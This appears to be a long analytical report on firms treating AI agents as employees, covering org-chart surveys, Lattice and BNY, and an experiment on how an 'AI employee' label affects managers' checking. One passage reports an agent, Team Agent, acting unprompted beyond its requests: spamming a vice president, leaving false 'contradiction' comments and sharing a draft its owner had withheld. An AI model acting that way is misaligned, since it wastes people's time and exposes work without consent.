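Some employers were treating AI agents as members of the organization nine months before Ahuja's panel. In January 2026, Emma Wiles of Boston University and three researchers at the BCG Henderson Institute, a think tank within the consulting firm BCG, surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources (HR) and finance. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reports that 23% said their company lists AI agents on its org chart or work chart, and 31% said its leaders present AI as an employee or teammate. The paper's draft dates the survey to January 2025, but this is probably a slip, because the study's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026), puts the fieldwork in January 2026.

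Among managers whose companies list AI agents on their org charts, only 51% said their leaders call AI a teammate or employee.

Managers answered yes or no to the statement "My company has AI agents listed on our org and/or work charts". A note defined agents broadly, as software or tools that take on tasks or roles. A manager could truthfully say yes if an agent had a box on the org chart and a line to a supervisor, which is closer to what Ahuja was predicting, but also if a finance team had marked one step as automated in a diagram of how invoices move.

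### Which companies do it most

Wiles and colleagues found listed agents most often in large companies and in technology and financial services. They published the make-up of the groups that answered yes and no, from which we can estimate how common the practice is in each kind of company. Companies with more than 10,000 staff, for example, employed 31% of the managers who said yes and 17% of those who said no. The share of managers at such companies who said yes is therefore about

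(0.23 × 0.31) / (0.23 × 0.31 + 0.77 × 0.17) ≈ 0.35

The other rows below use the same method, which counts everyone who did not say yes as a no.

| Where the manager works | Estimated share reporting listed agents |
|---|---|
| Up to 500 staff | 15% |
| 501 to 5,000 staff | 22% |
| 5,001 to 10,000 staff | 27% |
| More than 10,000 staff | 35% |
| Technology | 28% |
| Financial services | 26% |
| Healthcare | 23% |
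| Manufacturing and construction | 21% |
| Professional services | 18% |

The difference between small and large companies is too big to be due to chance. The differences between industries are less certain. The survey included only about 140 to 230 managers from each industry, so a gap of five points could easily come from who happened to answer.

Lower-ranking managers were also more likely to report listed agents. By the same calculation, about 30% of ordinary managers did, compared with 20% of directors and vice presidents and 17% of executives. This is surprising, because executives should know best what is on the company's official chart. Perhaps more of the executives surveyed came from small companies, where the practice is rarer. Many of the charts may also belong to single teams, whose managers see them every week but whose executives never do.

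### Why this isn't 23% of companies

Wiles and colleagues recruited their managers through an expert network, a firm that pays professionals to share what they know about their work. Participants had to work in the private sector, have at least two years' experience, supervise others or review their work, and check budgets, job descriptions or similar documents at least once a quarter. About 85% were in the United States. The rest came from Canada and the European Union, according to Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, an article from an MIT research group.

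The survey counted managers, so it could count a company with many managers more than once. Suppose one large company lists agents and employs 50 HR and finance managers, while 50 small companies list none and employ one such manager each. If all 100 managers answer, half will say yes, although only one of the 51 companies lists agents. Most companies are small, so a count of companies would probably be closer to the 15% in the table's first row than to 23%.

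The true figure could be lower still, because people who join an expert network may follow new technology more closely than their peers. Four in five of those in the survey used AI language models at least once a week. It could also be higher, because HR and finance are only two departments, and a company's engineers might have dozens of agents on their work chart without the finance manager knowing.

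Some of the yes answers are also a little doubtful. Managers who said their company lists agents were more likely to say that it presents AI as a tool, as a teammate and as a way to advance a career, but they were also twice as likely (18% against 9%) to say that it discourages using AI. A large company can send mixed messages, but some people tend to agree with any statement in a survey, and Wiles and colleagues did not ask to see any org charts.

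With 1,261 answers, random error is about two percentage points either way. Recruitment and the loose wording could cause much larger errors, and a larger survey with the same design would have the same problems.

### What other surveys asked

Several other surveys asked about different things, so their figures are not directly comparable. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), the consulting firm McKinsey's annual global survey, asked whether organisations are "scaling" agents, which roughly means going beyond trials. *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (EconoTimes, 2026) covers a poll of senior executives responsible for AI, who are more likely than most to work somewhere that uses it heavily. A survey by the accounting firm KPMG, described in Accounting Today's *Agentic AI deployments more than doubled over 2025*, asked partly about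 the future.

| Survey | What people reported or expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wiles and colleagues | Their company lists agents on an org or work chart | 23% |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Their organisation is scaling agents | 40% at organisations with revenue above $1 billion, 22% at smaller ones |
| IBM, in EconoTimes | Agents act across workflows | 48% |
| KPMG, in Accounting Today | Agents will be able to take leading roles in managing specific projects within two to three years | 44% |

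Only the first row is about charts, but the others are a useful check because a company would normally have to use agents before listing them. Wiles and colleagues cite two surveys from 2025 that put the share of organisations using agents at 23% and 35%. If 23% of companies also listed agents on a chart, between about two-thirds and all of the companies using agents had done so. That is hard to believe, because most companies have no need to list them. It is more likely that the managers in the survey worked at companies unusually keen on agents, or that many of them had a workflow diagram in mind.

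Listing AI agents has probably become more common since January. In the McKinsey survey, the share of large organisations scaling agents rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while the share of smaller ones stayed at 22%. If companies tend to list agents as they use them more, most of the growth will have been at large companies, where listing was already most common.

### Lattice's three-day experiment

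Claims about named companies are easier to check than anonymous survey answers. The best-known attempt to put agents on org charts, by the HR software company Lattice, failed. On 9 July 2024 Lattice announced that its customers would be able to give "digital workers" official employee records. In *Today, Lattice Makes History and Leads the Way in Responsible Employment*, its chief executive, Franklin (2024), wrote that each would have training, goals, performance measures, access to suitable systems and a manager, just as "any person would". The announcement included a picture of an org chart with a sales agent called Piper on it.

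The reaction on LinkedIn was hostile, even from within the AI industry. Sawyer Middeleer of the AI sales company Aomni objected that treating agents as employees "disrespects the humanity of your real employees" (Rogelberg, 2024, *A $3 billion software unicorn scrapped its plan to give AI ‘workers’*). On 12 July Lattice added a note to its announcement saying it would not pursue digital workers in the product.

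A month later, Franklin told HR Brew (*Lattice CEO explains ‘big misunderstanding’ over AI rollout*, 2024) that people had taken the plan to mean that AI is human, when its purpose was the opposite. Agents would have had a separate type of record and a different colour on the chart, with a named person responsible for each. That design is sensible, and it gives each agent the owner that Ahuja's remarks implied it needs. But readers of the July announcement could hardly have guessed it, because Franklin had written there about employing AI "as responsibly as we employ people".

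Lattice was selling a feature for other companies' org charts, and withdrew it before showing whether customers would use it. The case is often misremembered. For example, Rogelberg (2026), in *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats*, calls the digital workers "new hires of sorts" that Lattice itself would manage. Franklin wrote that over half of the HR leaders Lattice had asked in its online community were already planning to hire digital workers, which hints at demand. But she gave no number of replies, and people who join a software company's forum are not typical employers.

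### BNY's digital employees

BNY, the New York bank formerly called BNY Mellon, has gone much further than Lattice did, with less fuss. By July 2025 it had dozens of what it calls digital employees, with their own logins and human line managers, according to HR Grapevine's *BNY Mellon gives agentic AI 'staff' logins & human managers* (2025). In October, Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025) reported that the bank had passed 100 digital employees and that they now had email addresses and performance reviews. By February 2026 BNY had 134 of them and about 48,100 human employees, according to InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026).

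Microsoft, which supplies BNY with cloud computing and AI tools, reported in a May case study that the bank had nearly 140 digital employees, or about one for every 340 human employees. The total had grown by around 30 between October and February, but by perhaps only half a dozen in the next three months. BNY planned to add more.

The number is small partly because of what BNY counts. Each digital employee combines several agents, and BNY's *AI In the Next Phase* distinguishes digital employees from the agents that staff build for their own use. The bank seems to reserve the title for systems with a lasting job, which avoids having to put short-lived agents on an org chart.

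One of these jobs is to repair addresses on international payments. If an address contains only "York", the digital employee uses a mapping service to determine whether it's the city in the United Kingdom or a place in South Africa or Western Australia. It then checks the country code and passes the corrected payment to a person for review. Microsoft reported that such checks used to take five or six minutes and now take under 30 seconds. Another digital employee drafts replies to clients asking about late transfers, and a manager reads each draft before it goes out.

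Managers supervise this work partly through a live dashboard that shows how many items each digital employee has processed, how long they took, how many it missed and how often reviewers approved the results. Rachel Lewis, who oversaw nine digital employees and thousands of people in payment operations, told Picker and Shah (2026), in *Digital Employees, AI Bootcamps*, that the software does "very specific repetitive tasks". The digital employees had no names at that point. They now have avatars and employee numbers in the corporate directory, though they may already have had them then.

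A directory entry with a named supervisor contains nearly all the information in an org chart box. Many companies use software that draws the chart automatically from the directory, so BNY's digital employees may well appear on one, but none of these accounts describes such a chart. The "new org chart" in Microsoft's case study is a prediction that the bank will have fewer human employees at the bottom doing routine processing and more in the middle doing analysis.

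BNY's HR department is also setting up a "Digital Employee Agency" to help managers decide whether a piece of work needs an employee, a contractor or a digital employee. The agency would introduce new digital employees, manage their scorecards and eventually replace them, which is close to what Lattice proposed. BNY is one of the most heavily regulated banks in the world, and a bank has to be able to show who approved a payment, so it has a stronger practical reason than most companies to give each agent a login and a supervisor. We may therefore learn more from BNY about other banks than about, say, restaurant chains. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026), published four days before Ahuja's panel, discussed both BNY and DBS, a bank in Singapore.

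### Cloudflare and the weaker cases

Cloudflare gave much less detail about its agents. Michelle Zatlyn said it hires "both employees and agents", but she did not say how many agents it has or who supervises them. The other details Estrada reported from her are about people. Cloudflare wants all of its roughly 5,000 staff to build things, it promised to take on more than 1,000 interns in 2026, and it put a finance director who used agents heavily in charge of the finance team's move to AI.

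An executive at an unnamed logistics company told Wiles and colleagues that the company treats an AI agent, which has a job description and performance targets, as an equal member of the team. Krass mentions HurumoAI, whose one product is an app that procrastinates on the user's behalf. The journalist Evan Ratliff is the only human there and has two AI co-founders, Kyle Law and Megan Flores. Its org chart would consist almost entirely of agents, but Ratliff set the company up partly as a joke.

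The table sorts the main cases by what each company is known to have done, from the weakest evidence to the strongest.

| Evidence | Case | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| An executive's phrase | Cloudflare, October 2026 | No detail about any agent |
| A count of agents beside human staff | BNY, February 2026 | BNY decides which systems count |
| A login and a human supervisor | BNY, since July 2025 | Companies also give logins to ordinary software |
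| A directory entry with an employee number | BNY, May 2026 | Described by one of its suppliers |
| An entry on an org chart | Lattice, July 2024 | A product picture, withdrawn after three days |

Block's agents in Buzz belong roughly in the third row, since each has its own identity and an owner. The last row has no company known to have put an agent on its own chart, but that is weak evidence that none has. Org charts are mostly internal, and a company that added an agent to one would have little reason to publish it, especially after what happened to Lattice. The survey suggests that many such charts exist, though nobody outside the companies has seen them, so Ahuja's "couple companies" could easily be real.

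Some employers are moving away from treating agents like employees. HR Grapevine's *Why top CHROs say we must stop treating AI agents like employees* (2026) reported in March that HR chiefs at some of the largest American companies had begun to distinguish more sharply between people and agents, after a year in which companies tried giving agents names, job titles and targets. Listed agents seem to be most common at companies like these, so the practice may be spreading to new companies while some early adopters reconsider it.

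### What managers are comfortable with

Managers are more comfortable supervising an AI agent than seeing one on the org chart. Wiles and colleagues asked about both at the end of an experiment on how managers check work. Of those surveyed, 813 completed the experiment properly. In the most relevant group, 57% said they would be comfortable managing an AI employee, but only 33% were comfortable with an agent on their company's org chart.

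Those percentages describe roughly 200 people at companies that did not list agents. The researchers had told them that an AI tool produced the documents they were checking. Including managers in the same part of the experiment whose companies do list agents raises the two figures only slightly, to 58% and 35%. The researchers counted neutral answers as not comfortable, so the rest were not necessarily opposed.

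Managers may become slightly more comfortable with having an AI agent on the org chart once their company lists one. About 41% of managers at companies that already did so were comfortable with it, roughly nine points more than among other managers. The gap is small enough to be chance, and it could also mean that companies list agents where managers mind less.

In the same group of roughly 200, 90% were excited about what AI could do for their productivity, about 85% were willing to give feedback or coaching to improve the drafts, and only 21% worried about their own jobs, so a general dislike of AI can't explain the reluctance. They seem willing to look after an agent but not to accept what its place on the chart implies about the people around it. According to Krass, one manager told the researchers that putting AI on the org chart is the way to make people feel they can be "easily replaced".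 A company that wants someone to answer for each agent would probably meet less resistance if it assigned supervisors, as BNY has, and kept the agents off the chart.

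## What happens when managers are told an AI employee did the work

In a randomised experiment, Wiles and colleagues found that managers checked documents about equally well whether they were told the drafter was an AI tool, an "AI employee" or a human. Across all 813 managers, who came from the survey on listed agents, the label had no significant effect on any main outcome. The effect reported in headlines appeared only among managers whose companies already list AI agents, 23% of those surveyed. When told an AI employee had done the work, these managers found fewer errors, asked more often for someone else to review it and felt less responsible for it.

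### The same documents with three different drafters

Four days after the survey opened, the researchers invited the managers to check five documents containing planted errors. HR managers all received the same five job descriptions, and finance managers all received the same five budget documents. They had 20 minutes to check as many as they could, highlighting and commenting on anything that looked wrong. The researchers randomly assigned which introduction each manager read.

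Some finance managers read that they had drafted the budgets themselves with an AI tool they had "recently started using". Others read that the drafter was ALEX-3, "your AI employee", which had joined their team six months earlier as a direct report and appeared on the department's org chart. The rest read much the same about Alex, a human recently hired from a similar job elsewhere.

These introductions differ in more than the drafter's title. The researchers also changed the manager's role from using a tool to supervising a drafter, because companies that present agents as employees make that change too. But they also described the tool as new and ALEX-3 as having been on the team for six months. A sensible manager would check a new tool more carefully than a familiar one, whatever its title.

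Some managers missed the introduction. When the researchers later asked who had drafted the documents, 89% of the ALEX-3 group answered correctly, compared with about three-quarters of the other two groups. The measured effects are therefore probably somewhat smaller than the effects on managers who noticed the introduction.

### How the researchers measured checking and responsibility

The main measure of checking was the F1 score, which combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of the planted errors that a manager flagged. Precision is the share of the manager's flags that marked real errors. The score is

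F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 12 passages, 8 of which are wrong. Precision is 8/12, or 0.67, and recall is 8/20, or 0.40, so F1 is 0.50. Missing one more error with the same number of flags would lower F1 to 0.44. A manager who flagged every line would have perfect recall but a low F1, because most of the flags would be false alarms.

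The average manager in the AI tool group had a precision of 0.70 and a recall of 0.41, and the other groups' scores were very close. Managers missed nearly 60% of the errors regardless of who they thought wrote the documents. They had only four minutes per document if they wanted to finish, and none of the background they would have at work. Even so, the result is discouraging for any company that relies on one person to check the output of an automated process.

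The researchers then asked whether managers wanted someone else to review the documents as well. When this was free, 97% of the AI tool group said yes. The researchers had expected this, so they also asked a version that tied the choice to reward tickets. Managers who requested a review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Managers who declined kept the same number. Only 46% of the AI tool group requested a review on these terms.

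Finally, managers divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and the company's leadership.

### Results for all managers and for companies that list agents

The table shows the averages for the AI tool group and the estimated effect of attributing the documents to ALEX-3 instead.

| | All managers: AI tool | All managers: effect of ALEX-3 | Companies that list agents: AI tool | Companies that list agents: effect of ALEX-3 |
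|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.48 | 0.00 | 0.44 | −0.07 |
| Requested a review, with stakes | 46% | +2 points | 50% | +22 points |
| Responsibility: the manager | 59 | −1 | 51 | −9 |
| Responsibility: the AI system | 14 | +3 | 19 | +8 |
| Responsibility: the team | 21 | −3 | 21 | +3 |
| Responsibility: leadership | 5 | 0 | 8 | −3 |

For all managers together, the 95% interval for the F1 result runs from a fall of about four points to a rise of about three, so an overall fall of seven points is very unlikely.

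Calling the AI an employee also didn't make managers keener to use it. Around 89% of the AI tool group already wanted to adopt AI tools, which left little room for improvement. But the ALEX-3 group was more comfortable with the idea of managing an AI employee (69% against 58%). Giving agents job titles might therefore make managers more comfortable supervising them, but it probably wouldn't lead managers to use AI more.

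At companies that list agents, F1 fell seven points from 0.44, a 16% decline, and requests for review rose 22 points from 50%, a 44% increase. Recall fell from 0.37 to about 0.30, so a manager checking documents with 20 errors would have caught about six when the drafter was ALEX-3 and between seven and eight when it was a tool.

These managers moved responsibility mainly from themselves to the AI. They assigned slightly less to leadership, although executives are usually the ones who decide to bring in an agent and give it a job.

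Wiles doubts that trust in ALEX-3 explains why managers checked less carefully. In HCAMag's *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, she said managers don't necessarily think the work is good but feel "it's already not my job". The experiment gives her view some support, because the ALEX-3 label did not make managers significantly more confident about signing off the documents.

### Whether the extra reviews were a bad thing

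The experiment's data suggest that escalation was usually warranted, although Insights@Questrom, the news service of Boston University's business school, listed "unnecessary escalation" among the findings. Most managers probably caught fewer than half of the errors, so requesting a review usually won tickets. At companies that list agents, managers checked less well under the ALEX-3 label, but many seem to have known it, since the label raised the share who made the right choice given their own performance by about 17 percentage points.

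The extra reviews might even make up for the weaker checking. Suppose a second reviewer catches 37% of the errors that the first one missed. At companies that list agents, managers in the AI tool group caught 37% themselves and half of them requested a review, so together the reviewers would catch

0.37 + 0.50 × 0.37 × 0.63 ≈ 0.49

of the errors. With ALEX-3, managers caught 30% and 72% requested a review, which gives

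0.30 + 0.72 × 0.37 × 0.70 ≈ 0.49

The final documents would be equally accurate, but the company would pay for 22 more reviews for every 100 managers. Matthew Kropp, one of the researchers, likewise complained to Rogelberg that passing work on creates "churn and excess overhead". The calculation probably favors ALEX-3 slightly, because the errors that remain after one review may be the hardest to spot, and a second reviewer who hears that an AI employee wrote the documents may be less careful too. The researchers observed no second reviews, so nobody knows how accurate the final documents would have been.

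### How reliable the subgroup result is

If 23% of the 813 managers worked at companies that list agents, there were about 187 of them, or roughly 60 for each version of the introduction. The F1 comparison uses fewer, perhaps 50 in each group, because one manager in eight submitted no reviewed documents. The researchers planned for about 260 managers in each group, which was enough for comparisons across the whole sample but left this subgroup small.

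Wiles and colleagues' graphs show 90% intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95% intervals and make the results look more certain. The next table shows how much the effect of ALEX-3 differed between companies that list agents and those that don't, with 95% intervals calculated from the standard errors in the draft.

| | Difference in the effect of ALEX-3 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | −0.08 | −0.16 to −0.01 |
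| Requested a review, with stakes | +25 points | +8 to +42 |
| Responsibility: the manager | −10 | −20 to 0 |
| Responsibility: the AI system | +7 | −1 to +14 |

The evidence is strongest for the extra requests for review. The F1 result is barely significant by the usual test, and the two shifts in responsibility narrowly miss significance. Wiles and colleagues looked for this kind of difference in 24 outcomes, where chance alone would normally produce about one significant result. They found four, though these overlap (recall, for example, is part of F1). The whole pattern is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but any one effect could be much smaller than it looks.

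The regression behind the headline figures also assumes that working at a company that lists agents makes the same difference to managers in the AI tool group as to those in the human group, and therefore compares ALEX-3 with both groups combined. But at these companies, managers who thought a human had drafted the documents did better and took more responsibility than those who thought an AI tool had, so including them in the baseline makes ALEX-3 look worse.

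We can use the averages in the draft to estimate the direct gap between ALEX-3 and the AI tool at companies that list agents. F1 was about 5 points lower with ALEX-3, rather than 7, and requests for review were about 19 points higher, rather than 22. Managers took about 5 points less responsibility, rather than 9, and gave the AI about 5 more, rather than 8. These rough figures suggest that calling an AI system an employee instead of a tool matters less than the published results imply.

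The researchers included the human drafter to find out whether managers simply check less when they supervise someone. They repeated the analysis with the human group as the baseline and concluded that managers treat an AI employee differently from a human one. However, the repeat isn't a separate test, because changing the baseline only rearranges the same regression. Its key numbers match the original's to the third decimal place.

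The draft paper's separate estimates for the human drafter are more useful. At companies that list agents, managers who believed a human had drafted the documents scored about 5 points higher on F1 than the baseline, and their review requests were 14 points lower. Managers who believed ALEX-3 had drafted them scored below the baseline and requested more reviews, which would suggest that delegation alone doesn't make managers careless. But these estimates also come from about 60 managers or fewer, and across the whole sample the human group checked no better than the others.

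### Whether the researchers planned the subgroup analysis

The researchers committed to the experiment's basic design in advance. According to Bedard, they registered the trial on 6 January 2026 and began the experiment three days later. The draft's date of January 2025 is a mistake.

The public part of the registration includes error detection and requests for review among the outcomes. It does not mention splitting managers by whether their companies list agents, or dividing responsibility into points. Wiles and colleagues write that they registered responsibility as an outcome, so it may be in the full analysis plan, which isn't public. In *Who Holds the Hot Potato?*, Ragnar Heil (2026) discussed a newer version of the paper and noted that the split by listing was not the main one the researchers had registered.

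The researchers may have planned the split as a secondary analysis, or turned to it after finding nothing in the whole sample. Their reason for it is plausible. A manager who has never seen an AI employee may treat ALEX-3 as a silly name for a tool, while one whose company lists agents has reason to take the title seriously.

But the opposite result would have been just as easy to explain, because managers who work alongside agents have seen the agents' mistakes and might check their work more carefully. In the survey, 66% of managers at companies that list agents said they review AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% at other companies.

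These companies also differ from others in ways the experiment could not control, because the researchers randomly chose who read about ALEX-3 but companies chose for themselves whether to list agents. Wiles and colleagues checked whether daily AI use, working in the technology industry or being at a company with more than 1,000 staff produced the same pattern. None did, which rules out some of the simplest alternative explanations.

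The researchers did not report the same check for rank, although lower-ranking managers were more likely to say that their companies list AI agents on the org chart. Junior managers may also be more used to passing work up to their own managers.

In the check on company size, the ALEX-3 label moved about 5.5 points of responsibility to the AI at companies with up to 1,000 staff, but hardly any at larger ones. Listed agents are most common at large companies, so size can't explain the main finding, that the shift appears at companies that list agents. But it is strange that the shift also appears at small companies, which seldom list them. Patterns like this turn up easily when researchers divide a sample in several ways.

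A new experiment with about 260 managers per group, all from companies that list agents on their org charts, would give a much firmer answer. It still wouldn't show what happens when a company adds agents to its own. To find that out, researchers would have to compare managers before and after the change, ideally at a company that introduced it in some departments earlier than in others.

### How the press reported it

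Most readers heard about the finding without learning that it applied to only a minority of managers. Kropp, Bedard and colleagues presented it in *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees*, published in Harvard Business Review in May. BCG's summary of the article reports that managers identified 18% fewer errors when AI "was framed as an employee", but does not mention the subgroup.

In MIT Technology Review, O'Donnell's *AI agents are not your "coworkers"* (2026) also presented the 18% as a result for managers in general. The newsletter Confluence (2026) gave no percentages and also did not specify the group. PYMNTS's *The AI Hire Doesn't Answer to Anyone* (2026) gave the correct group for the decline in error detection but not for the increase in requests for review.

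| Account | Decline in errors found | Limited to companies that list agents? |
|---|---|---|
| BCG's summary of Kropp and colleagues | 18% | No |
| Rogelberg, Fortune | No figure | No |
| O’Donnell, MIT Technology Review | 18% | No |
| Confluence | No figure | No |
| PYMNTS | 16% | Yes, but not for requests for review |
| HCAMag | 16% | Yes |
| Krass, MIT | 16% | Yes |

The percentages vary partly because the paper has changed. Heil gives 17% for the version discussed in November. The figures may also refer to different measures. In the March draft, F1, which depends on both errors found and false alarms, fell by 16%, while recall, the share of errors found, fell by about 19%. Leaving out the subgroup matters far more than a difference of two or three points, because the effect was close to zero for most managers.

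The draft also doesn't support Rogelberg's report in Fortune that participants in the AI employee group were 7% more worried about AI replacing them and had 10% less trust in how companies would use it. The ALEX-3 label had no significant effect on job fears. Managers whose leaders present AI as a teammate did have greater job fears and lower trust, but those are correlations from the earlier survey. Those leaders may also be the ones cutting jobs, which would worry managers whatever the leaders called the software. The trust question was about how a manager's own company talks about AI, so reading about an imaginary ALEX-3 could hardly have caused the answers.

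The researchers contributed to this confusion. On the BCG Henderson Institute's website, Kropp, Bedard and colleagues write that they found "in a randomized experiment" that humanising AI can erode professional identity and trust, but in the March draft both findings come from the survey.

Some of the resulting advice went well beyond the evidence. Confluence told its readers to "leave the org charts alone", and Jenna Young, a consultant quoted in Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse*, advised against any workplace language that humanises AI tools. Kropp's advice was more careful than his article's headline. He told Rogelberg that companies may name their AI systems and put them on org charts, provided they watch for changes in how people behave and manage them.

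### Felt and enforceable responsibility

One manager the researchers interviewed works with an AI agent called Kevin. Krass says that when something goes wrong, people there ask, "Why did Kevin make a mistake?" Another manager told the researchers that the company wouldn't give an AI a bad performance review or withhold its bonus, but still considered the mistake to be "on the technology".

Wiles and colleagues use the term "accountability wedge" for the gap between felt and enforceable responsibility. Felt responsibility is how much people blame themselves or others for a result. Enforceable responsibility depends on who can face consequences for it. People can blame an AI employee, but it has no pay or career to lose.

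The draft's example is an invoicing agent called Heath Ledger, which matches each invoice to a purchase order and recommends whether to pay. A manager has to approve the payment. Suppose the agent matches an invoice to the wrong order and the manager approves the payment without looking closely. The company can correct the agent's instructions or stop using it, but neither gives the agent a reason to be more careful. Only the manager and the people who set up the agent have a reason to be more careful, and that reason is weaker if they all blame Heath Ledger for the mistake.

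Managers normally share responsibility with human subordinates. In the experiment, managers who thought Alex had drafted the documents gave their team about 35 points, compared with 21 in the AI tool group. A human Alex would want to avoid repeating a mistake, so when Alex shares the blame, some of the motive to be careful passes to Alex too. That motive is lost when managers give the points to ALEX-3. The loss is limited, though, because even at companies that list agents, managers assigned only about a quarter of the responsibility to ALEX-3 and the rest to people.

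According to Heil, the newer version of the paper describes a "hot potato" effect, in which managers pass responsibility along. Requesting another review "creates a record that the manager did not sign off alone", which may protect the manager if someone later finds an error. The second reviewer can assume that the manager has already caught the obvious mistakes, so two people may check a document without either reading it properly.

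The researchers recommend making a named person answerable for each agent. Wiles told HCAMag that every agent should be "owned by a person" whom the company will hold responsible if the agent does something wrong. The researchers also want companies to set minimum standards for reviewing important decisions and to make sure a second review adds to the first person's checking instead of replacing it.

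The experiment did not test this remedy, but its design suggests that naming a supervisor may not be enough. Managers in the ALEX-3 group read that ALEX-3 was their direct report, so it already had a named human supervisor. Those at companies that list agents on org charts still took less responsibility for its work. Listing a supervisor on an org chart may let everyone know whom to call without making that person check the work more carefully. Wiles's version is stronger because the owner knows in advance that the agent's mistakes will count as their own. The researchers could test it by telling some managers this and comparing their F1 scores with those of the original ALEX-3 group.

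A company would also have to decide what an agent's owner is responsible for. The person who sets up an invoicing agent can answer for its instructions and access, but twenty other managers may approve the payments it recommends. If the owner takes the blame for all those payments, the approvers have even less reason to check them closely. It would be fairer to hold the owner responsible for how the agent works and each approver responsible for what they sign. Both would need enough time to do their jobs properly, or the named person becomes a scapegoat for errors nobody could have caught.

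Block's Buzz records an owner for every agent, and BNY gives its digital employees human managers, so both companies already have a named person responsible for each agent. BNY also tracks how often reviewers approve the work, but a high approval rate can mean either that the work is good or that reviewers have stopped reading it. The bank could find out which by planting a few known errors, as the researchers did, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

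## Studies of people and agents working in the same team

The managers in the labelling experiment never worked with ALEX-3, but other researchers have studied people and agents who do share work. Their studies offer little evidence about titles, but a good deal about what agents do unprompted and when the people in charge of them stop paying attention.

### An agent with its own account in more than 20 teams

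Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026), in *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, describe an arrangement close to the one Ahuja predicted. Over five months, more than 20 existing teams at a large technology company (apparently Google, where the researchers work) let an agent called Team Agent into their chats and documents. It had its own account, and a team could give it the same access as a human colleague. People could tag it with a request, but it also acted unprompted. Its developers had instructed it to be friendly so that people would treat it as a teammate.

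Some of the paper's authors built the agent. A separate group, which had no part in designing it, interviewed 17 people from 11 teams in June and July 2026. Eleven were software engineers, and they had used the agent for between a week and five months. The interviewers deliberately recruited both people who liked it and people who didn't, so the interviews can show what kinds of problems arise but not how common they are.

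Some of the agent's unprompted actions were useful. It suggested turning a long group chat exchange into a meeting, and it steered two people who were dominating a 1,500-person channel into a side thread. One participant said it had found a fault in a way no human would have tried.

Others wasted people's time. The agent tagged a vice president in 16 separate bug reports. It also left comments across one team's documents about "contradictions" that were only differences between older and newer versions, and the developers lost much of a morning dealing with the comments. When someone mentioned in chat that a poster was going well, the agent posted a link to the unfinished draft, which its owner had not wanted anyone to see. A better org chart might have kept the vice president out of the bug reports, but org charts don't show whether a draft is ready to share.

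One participant described a "bystander effect" in the team's chat. When somebody asked for help and the agent replied, colleagues stayed silent "because they assume someone is handling it", even if the agent's reply didn't help. This resembles the way some managers passed responsibility to ALEX-3, but here the agent's visible activity seems to have been enough to cause the effect, whatever its title. One account isn't enough to tell how often this happens, but a team could check by comparing how long people wait for a human reply with and without the agent in the channel.

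Colleagues disagreed sharply about the agent's personality. One team gave it a name and female pronouns, while people elsewhere disliked its praise and emojis. Several felt watched, especially after it privately criticised someone's sarcastic joke, and some moved sensitive conversations to chats that it couldn't read. People who felt they had chosen to try the agent forgave more of its mistakes than those who felt their employer had imposed it. Employees may therefore respond worse to agents if a company requires them on every team's chart than if it lets teams decide.

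Qadri and colleagues conclude that neither "tool" nor "teammate" adequately describes an AI agent. A person using a tool starts the work, sets its limits and answers for the result, whereas Team Agent started work itself and assigned tasks to people. But "teammate" implies someone who cares about their reputation and can feel shame, which is partly how companies hold employees to account. They prefer to call agents a new kind of "non-human organizational actor". They want companies to give agents separate permissions, make their actions easy to undo and state who is responsible for them. Those rules seem more useful than the new term, and a company could adopt them all and still call its agent a tool.

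The researchers also recommend stating where an agent sits in the hierarchy. One participant compared the agent to an intern taking instructions from nine people, and a line on an org chart could at least show whose instructions take priority. This is the study's best argument for putting agents on the chart. However, the researchers did not compare teams with and without a defined position for the agent, and they relied on what people told them rather than measuring the teams' work.

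### How much mixed teams produce

In *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025), Ju and Aral measured output. In October 2024 they randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with either another person or an agent, and gave each pair 40 minutes to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The agent could chat, write text and choose or generate images, but only people could submit an ad.

People working with an agent produced 50% more ads each than people working with another person, but the human pairs still produced more in total. Based on the researchers' totals, a person and an agent made about 5.8 ads together, while two people made about 7.6. Replacing one of two people with an agent therefore halved the number of staff and reduced output by about a quarter.

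Independent raters scored the mixed pairs' text about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale and their images about 0.1 points lower. When the researchers ran a sample of the ads on the social network X, ads from the two kinds of pair did equally well on clicks and cost. The mixed pairs' ads were more similar to one another. Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so we can't tell how many of the 5.8 ads the person would have made without help.

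The agent used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and its poor judgment of images is now mostly of historical interest. But agents may remain much better at some tasks than others even as particular weaknesses are fixed. In 2026, a participant in Qadri and colleagues' study still found Team Agent excellent at debugging and bad at social norms, a combination the participant rarely saw in people.

Earlier findings are also mixed. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) summarises a field experiment at Procter & Gamble in which individuals with AI matched teams without it on innovation tasks. A review of 106 experiments found that, on average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. Adding an agent can therefore improve a team's results even when the agent would have done better by itself.

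Rules for working together don't automatically recover that loss. Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026), in *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, studied 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap, who worked in pairs with Microsoft's Copilot. Some pairs used it however they liked. Others had to meet online, talk through the task and have Copilot write a first draft from the transcript. The pairs with this fixed procedure produced fewer and worse documents. But many of them never managed to meet, and only 37 of the 165 people the researchers could classify used Copilot jointly as planned. The fixed-procedure pairs also all worked in the afternoon and the others in the morning, so the time of day may have affected the results. The study is better evidence that a complicated procedure can fail in practice than that joint work with AI is a bad idea.

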